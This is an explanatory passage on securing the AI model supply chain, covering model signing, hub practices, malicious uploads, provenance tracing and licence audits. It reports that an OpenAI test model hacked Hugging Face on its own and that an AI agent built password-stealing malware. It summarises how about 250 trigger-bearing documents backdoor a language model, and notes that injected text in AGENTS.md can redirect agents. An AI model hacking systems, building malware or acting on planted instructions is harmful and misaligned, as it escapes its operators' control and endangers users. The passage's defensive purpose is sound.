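NVIDIA was the first large adopter. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in the NGC Catalog, its own model hub, since March 2025. That was before version 1.0, so NVIDIA was probably one of the early users whose signatures needed special support. Signed models, including Meta's Llama 3.1, have a badge on their pages. NVIDIA's signature on Llama 3.1 shows that NVIDIA published this copy, and users have to trust NVIDIA to have taken the right files from Meta.

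NVIDIA's ready-to-run model packages, called NIM, compare checksums automatically when they download files, but checking a model's signature is a separate task. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes the steps. The user finds the 64-character identifier of the model's configuration, looks up the matching version in the NGC catalogue, downloads the model, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and runs the verification tool. Because the certificate also comes from NGC, an intruder who controlled NGC could replace all three downloads and the check would still succeed. A user who had saved the certificate earlier would detect the replacement, but the instructions do not suggest saving it.

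Google's Kaggle tried a method that requires almost no extra work from users, which OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes as an experiment. People uploaded models as usual, and Kaggle signed each one in the background under the uploader's Kaggle identity. To do this, a hub must become an identity provider whose logins Sigstore accepts, as it accepts GitHub's. The hub also controls who may sign for an organisation, so that a stranger cannot upload a model as "Meta". Kaggle then checks the signature itself and shows the result on the model's page. In July 2026, Maruseac spoke of this as something Kaggle was doing, but did not say how many models it covered.

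Signing at upload is convenient, but if someone alters the weights on the company's server between training and upload, Kaggle will sign the altered version. CoSAI's guide therefore recommends signing as soon as possible after training, and calls a second signature at publication worthwhile. Google stated that even the early signature protects users only if nobody has compromised the training system.

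IBM signs its Granite models through its own Sigstore login service, but IBM's *Signature verification* calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change in ways that break existing uses. Red Hat's *Release Notes* list model signing as a "Technology Preview" in the company's commercial signing product. All of these companies, including Kaggle's owner, helped develop OMS. Adoption by a large hub or laboratory that had no part in writing the standard would be stronger evidence of demand.

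### What hubs and frameworks still lack

The most obvious gap is that Hugging Face does not sign the models it receives, although a publisher can put a model.sig file in a folder there. In a proposal on the project's GitHub page, *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, ralphbean notes that signing by the hub is still a goal on the OMS roadmap.

The toolkits that load models matter even more, because most people will never type a verification command. When version 1.0 came out, Sigstore's developers hoped that PyTorch or a similar toolkit would automatically sign a model when a programmer saved it. Fifteen months later, Maruseac was still describing automatic checks in PyTorch and Google's JAX toolkit as a possible future. He also wants them in programs such as Ollama, which downloads a model the first time somebody runs a script that needs it, so the user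 may never see the files.

Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an add-on that validates signed models for companies that run their software on Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many machines. A specialist has to set up the add-on, so it will not help a student who downloads a model to a laptop.

### One file for many claims

A version 1 signature means only that the signer approved this set of files. In CoSAI's guide, this is the first of three levels of maturity. At the second level, signed records link a model to the models and data it came from. At the third, they add details such as test results, which a company's software can check against its rules.

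Each of those claims currently needs its own file. In the GitHub proposal, ralphbean follows a model from its maker through Hugging Face to a company that uses it. The maker signs the model and adds an SBOM and a build record. Hugging Face then signs what it received, assuming it adds a signing feature. At the company, the security team adds a signature and a summary of its checks, the internal registry signs, and then the quality team adds its test results. The model ends up with eight signature files alongside its own two files. Maruseac said a long chain of changes could produce tens of signature files.

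The proposal is to put all claims about a model into one file, model.sigstore.jsonl, with each claim signed separately on its own line. Every line refers to the model by the same root digest, computed from the manifest, and anyone can add a line without affecting the others.

Anyone can also delete a line without invalidating the others, because the signatures protect the text of each claim but not the list as a whole. The model's own signature could cover the entire file, but then adding any line, such as the quality team's test results, would break it. In the companion proposal *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean rejects that option and leaves the problem to users' own rules. The bank could refuse to run any model whose file doesn't have lines from both its security team and its quality team.

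Such a rule catches a missing approval but may not catch a missing warning. If a hub adds a line recording a failed security scan and someone deletes it, the bank will not notice, because it had no reason to expect that line. To catch the deletion, the bank would have to require a passing scan from a named scanner and treat a missing result as a failure. That is sensible, but each user must then know in advance which claims matter.

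As of July 2026, the group had not settled the format. Maruseac himself raised the deleted-line problem and added that some tools might not recognize every kind of claim in the file. Version 2 must also keep accepting existing signatures.

He also hopes to sign datasets and the instruction files that guide AI agents. AGENTS.md, for example, is a text file that contains instructions for how a coding agent should work on a particular project. Someone who slips a sentence into it could redirect the agent without changing the model's weights. The tool already handles a model as a folder of files, so to sign datasets and instruction files, the developers mainly have to change the label for what the signature covers. An instruction file is also easier to judge than a model because a person can read it before signing.

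## Attacks and audits: what signatures and provenance can and cannot catch

XZ Utils is a free compression program that many versions of Linux include. In March 2024 a Microsoft engineer found a backdoor in releases 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. Fedora, Debian, openSUSE and several other systems had already distributed the compromised package, according to CNCF TAG Security's *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz*. The attacker could have run commands on an affected machine through SSH, the usual program for remote login, without logging in.

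The attacker behind the XZ Utils backdoor had become one of the project's maintainers. DFRLab's *The 5×5—The XZ Backdoor* (2024), a set of expert interviews, describes how an account called JiaT75 contributed to the project while a group of accounts questioned whether its original maintainer could cope. The maintainer eventually gave JiaT75 maintainer access. Christopher Robinson, who chaired OpenSSF's Technical Advisory Council, told DFRLab that the attacker had become "the ultimate insider". Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* traces the campaign back to late 2021.

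A signature could not have exposed this attack, because it confirms only that a maintainer approved a file, and JiaT75 was a maintainer. Otto Kekäläinen, a Debian developer, said on the podcast Open Source Security (2025) that Debian's server accepts a package from him because he has signed it with his key. Signature checks are useful when someone instead alters source code on a download site.

Provenance might have helped more. Robinson said the attacker added malicious files while building and publishing the release, and he expected that automatically comparing source code with published files would foil similar attacks. If a hosted service had built XZ Utils from its public source, the attacker would have had to put the whole backdoor in that source, where reviewers could have seen it. They might still have missed it, because part of it was an unreadable file among the project's test data.

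Arasaratnam responded within weeks in *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert*, written with Robin Bender Ginn, head of the OpenJS Foundation, which houses JavaScript projects. They reported that strangers had also emailed OpenJS asking to become maintainers of a popular project, but OpenJS gave them no access. They wrote that such attacks are "difficult to detect or protect against programmatically" because they exploit trust. They recommended signed code changes, two-factor login and a second reviewer even for a maintainer's own work, but said these measures "will not thwart a persistent social engineering attack". They considered proper support for maintainers the main deterrent.

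It follows that a trusted maintainer can sign harmful work, although the alert does not put it that way. The same reasoning applies to AI models, which the alert does not mention. An employee authorized to publish a laboratory's models could tamper with the weights and then sign them, and reviewers would have no readable source code to compare them with. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) cites press reports that ByteDance fired an intern in 2024 for interfering with model training.

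### Fake models and the expected signer

An attacker on a model hub rarely needs to wait two years, because anyone can open an account. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer disclosed a malicious Hugging Face repository, Open-OSS/privacy-filter. It imitated an OpenAI project and contained a trojan, according to Sina's *HuggingFace现山寨OpenAI模型项目，内含恶意木马* (2026).

If the people behind Open-OSS had signed their files, Sigstore would have given them a genuine certificate in their own name. A check for any valid signature would then have passed, while a check for OpenAI's signature would have failed. The model-signing tool requires users to name the signer they expect, but somebody who mistakes Open-OSS for OpenAI may well name Open-OSS, especially if the repository's page supplies the command to copy. A bank would do better to get OpenAI's signing identity from OpenAI itself and put it on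 a list that the bank's software enforces. This only works for publishers who sign, because if OpenAI left the real model unsigned, a missing signature would not distinguish a fake from it.

Deleted accounts create a similar problem. If a hub lets a newcomer register a deleted account's name, every old script that requests a model under that name will fetch the newcomer's files. A signature tied to the original owner's company login would expose the switch, because the newcomer cannot use that login. A signature tied to the hub account might not, because if the hub's identity token contains only the account name, the newcomer can get a certificate that matches the old one. The hub could prevent this by never reissuing names, or by adding a permanent account number to the token for users to check.

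Attackers can also use a real publisher's account. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite researchers who found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, which attackers could have used to upload models in other people's names. If the publisher normally signs with a separate login, the attacker's upload will lack that signature. But if the hub signs automatically at upload, as Kaggle did in its experiment, it may sign the attacker's model too.

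Sometimes the user has no particular signer to expect. On 24 November 2026, a new account uploaded "llama-3.2-1b-tuned" to Hugging Face. Instead of weights, it contained a program for stealing passwords and keys. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the security company JFrog found that an AI agent had built it. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's secrets. That day, Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

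The name suggests a stranger's fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama. Meta doesn't sign strangers' honest versions either, so a missing Meta signature wouldn't have distinguished this upload from them. A company could accept only models from signers it has approved, which would have blocked this upload along with every unknown hobbyist's work. Most individual users would find that too strict. Even crude fakes can attract downloads. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму*, reported on counterfeit models that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker, and one of the most popular contained no neural network.

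### Changes to the files around the weights

People who run language models on their own computers usually download them as GGUF files. Each file contains the model's weights and a chat template, which is text that the program running the model wraps around every prompt. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. The victim count in the title is the number of downloads, which does not show how often the malware ran.

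In the main campaign, the attacker hid a Windows trojan after the weights in the model file, and later changed the chat template so that the model would print the command to unpack the trojan. The attacker could have signed both versions. A user who had saved the first version's digest would have noticed the change, but would already have had the trojan on disk.

An attacker can also leave someone else's weights untouched and change only the files around them. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a developer who pairs a harmless model with altered wrapper code and settings and re-uploads the bundle. According to the paper, existing defences rarely cover templates and settings. OMS, the OpenSSF signature format, covers these files if they are in the signed folder, so the altered bundle would fail a check against the original maker's signature. Wrapper code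 that the user downloads separately from GitHub would need its own signature.

Signatures are most useful when an intruder gets into the hub. This is a realistic threat. In July 2026, a model that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face on its own, according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI*. Users who checked the publisher's signature would reject any replaced weights, even if the hub took weeks to notice the break-in.

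### Poisoned training data

With data poisoning, an honest publisher may not know that anything is wrong. Earlier research usually assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

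Each of their poisoned documents began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random word fragments. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data.

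They compared the perplexity of each model's output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. Training on more clean text did not protect the largest models, which had seen more than 20 times as much of it as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. At the 0.1% share that earlier work assumed, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

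In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

These results are strong evidence about how much poison is needed, but weaker evidence about the danger to a finished product. Gibberish is easy to measure and less harmful than, say, a coding assistant that inserts security holes on command. The largest model was small by leading laboratories' standards. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related test, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

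If a company trained a model on those 250 documents and signed the model, the signature would be valid and the provenance record accurate. Once somebody finds the poisoned documents, the record can help trace the affected models, which is the second of the two purposes Maruseac described to Arasaratnam.

### Tracing a bad dataset with GUAC

GUAC (Graph for Understanding Artifact Composition) is an OpenSSF tool for this kind of search. It combines attestations and bills of materials from many sources into one graph that links each artifact to its components. The earlier chain of models, from a laboratory to a bank, would need four records, the last of which is an AIBOM, the equivalent of an SBOM for an AI system.

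| Record | Artifact | Ingredients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory's training record | General model | Web-text dataset |
| Second company's fine-tuning record | Customer-service model | General model; customer conversations |
| Hobbyist's compression record | Compressed model | Customer-service model |
| Bank's AIBOM | Chat assistant | Compressed model |

Suppose researchers discover poisoned pages in the web-text dataset. The bank looks up the dataset's digest in GUAC and follows the lines to everything made from it: the general model, the customer-service model, the compressed model and the bank's assistant. If the poison is in the customer conversations instead, the search leads to all of these except the general model.

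The search can only follow links that someone recorded. If the second company did not list the general model as an ingredient, a search from the web-text dataset would stop at the laboratory, and the bank would see no warning, just as if its model were clean. The digests also have to match. If the laboratory removed duplicate pages before training, it created a new dataset with a new digest, and GUAC can connect the two only if a record links them. Even a complete search only identifies models that used the bad data. Some of them may behave normally, so somebody must still test or retrain them.

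### Proving what was in the training data

Companies often refuse to publish their training data, and a digest of the whole dataset does not help an outsider who wants to know about one document. Besides signing models, Meiklejohn and colleagues, who include Maruseac, propose a way to answer such questions without revealing the rest of the data. Before releasing the model, the trainer does the following:

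1. For each training item D, the trainer computes a position from D and a secret key, using a verifiable random function. The position looks random, but the trainer can later prove that it is the correct one for D.
2. The trainer picks a random number r, computes the digest H(D, r) and stores it at that position. The random number keeps outsiders from guessing the item by hashing likely candidates.
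3. The trainer combines the stored digests in a tree, hashing them together level by level until one root digest remains, and publishes the root, for example in an AIBOM.

A photographer can then ask whether the training data included a particular picture. The trainer proves which position the picture would have and shows that the position either holds the picture's digest or is empty. The photographer checks the answer against the published root and learns nothing about the other items. After a poisoning attack, a trainer could use the same method to show which of the known bad documents it had trained on.

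The computation required is modest. Preparation took 96 seconds for 100 million items, and proving or checking a single item took tens of microseconds.

The harder problem is that the trainer might build the tree from the wrong data. A company could leave out a pirated collection of books, publish the root, and then truthfully prove that the books are absent from the tree. To prevent this, a trusted regulator could inspect the training data, or secure hardware could compute the root during training. A cryptographic proof of the training run would also work, but when the paper appeared nobody had made one practical for large models. The proofs also apply only to exact copies. If the trainer had resized the photographer's picture, the resized version would count as a different item, and the proof that the original was absent would be correct but misleading.

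### How many models have records

Few models have records detailed enough for such searches. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, collected the metadata of all 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face in August 2025. Only 7.1% of the entries listed any training dataset, while 29.6% listed a base model. The entries were also often incomplete. The researchers found 12,514 different dataset references in the part of the collection they examined, and could match 10,193 of them to a dataset on the site. A name is much less useful than a digest, because the dataset's owner may have changed the contents since the model was trained.

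Hugging Face has long let publishers sign their uploads with their own keys, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies that found publishers had signed fewer than 2% of models this way. Those studies predate OMS.

The audit mainly covered licences. Many publishers label their work with MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD, which let anyone reuse the work if they pass on the licence text and copyright notice. The researchers traced 124,278 chains from a dataset through a model to an application on GitHub, and checked the files in chains where all three had such labels. The licence text was missing from 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models. Only 2.3% of datasets and 3.2% of models had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of applications. Large organisations did no better. Of 462 datasets and models from 15 prominent publishers, seven had both.

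Even when a model came with the full licence text and a copyright notice, only 5.75% of its links to applications preserved the notice. For datasets with both, 16 of 58 links to models preserved it, but that sample is too small to conclude much from.

A missing licence file does not prove that a user lacks permission, and Jewitt and colleagues say they are not giving legal advice. Their search for files by name may also have missed some licences, although they estimated that it found about 94% of what a full scan would. More seriously, they could only follow chains whose publishers had named their data. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), a later audit with the same restriction, points out that such publishers may be more or less careful than others.

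The comparison with GitHub is still informative, because applications there mostly comply with the same licences. Hugging Face asks publishers to choose a licence label in the model's description, while programmers on GitHub are used to adding a licence file. Jewitt and colleagues suspect that this difference in design explains much of the gap. If so, provenance records will probably stay rare until hubs create them automatically or require them. Signing would not fix existing records, because signing a folder with a wrong label and no licence file only confirms who published it.

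### Signing as a base for other evidence

The developers of model signing accept that a signed model may be unsafe. Meiklejohn and colleagues call signing "a useful first step" and say that on its own it gives users no information about what a model does or how it was made. They compare it to Certificate Transparency, a public log of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. The log does not stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, but it lets the website's owner find and report one. Sigstore's log does the same for models. It also lets users confirm that they have the same version as everyone else, rather than one a hub has altered for them alone.

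They also answer critics who think that AI tools are changing too fast for such measures or that the measures cost too much. They propose that publishers sign their own models and that hubs adopt the measures before the toolkits do, so that changes in the toolkits matter less. As for cost, hashing and signing the largest version of Llama 3.1, about 2,276 GB, took 32 minutes on a powerful machine, nearly all of it for hashing. Their only reply to critics who think other problems with open models are more urgent is that attackers already exploit these ones.

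The better argument for signing is that other evidence depends on it. The bank can use an independent laboratory's backdoor test of a model only if it knows that the laboratory tested the same weights. A signed test report containing the model's digest lets the bank confirm this. The three maturity levels in CoSAI's guide follow the same logic.

This argument is right, but a signature's value then depends on the quality of the tests. A laboratory that did not know the trigger could honestly test one of the poisoned models from Souly and colleagues, find no backdoor and sign a report saying so. The report would be authentic and correctly matched to the weights, but its finding would be wrong. Meiklejohn and colleagues warn that transparency measures could become a box-ticking exercise that gives "a false sense of transparency".
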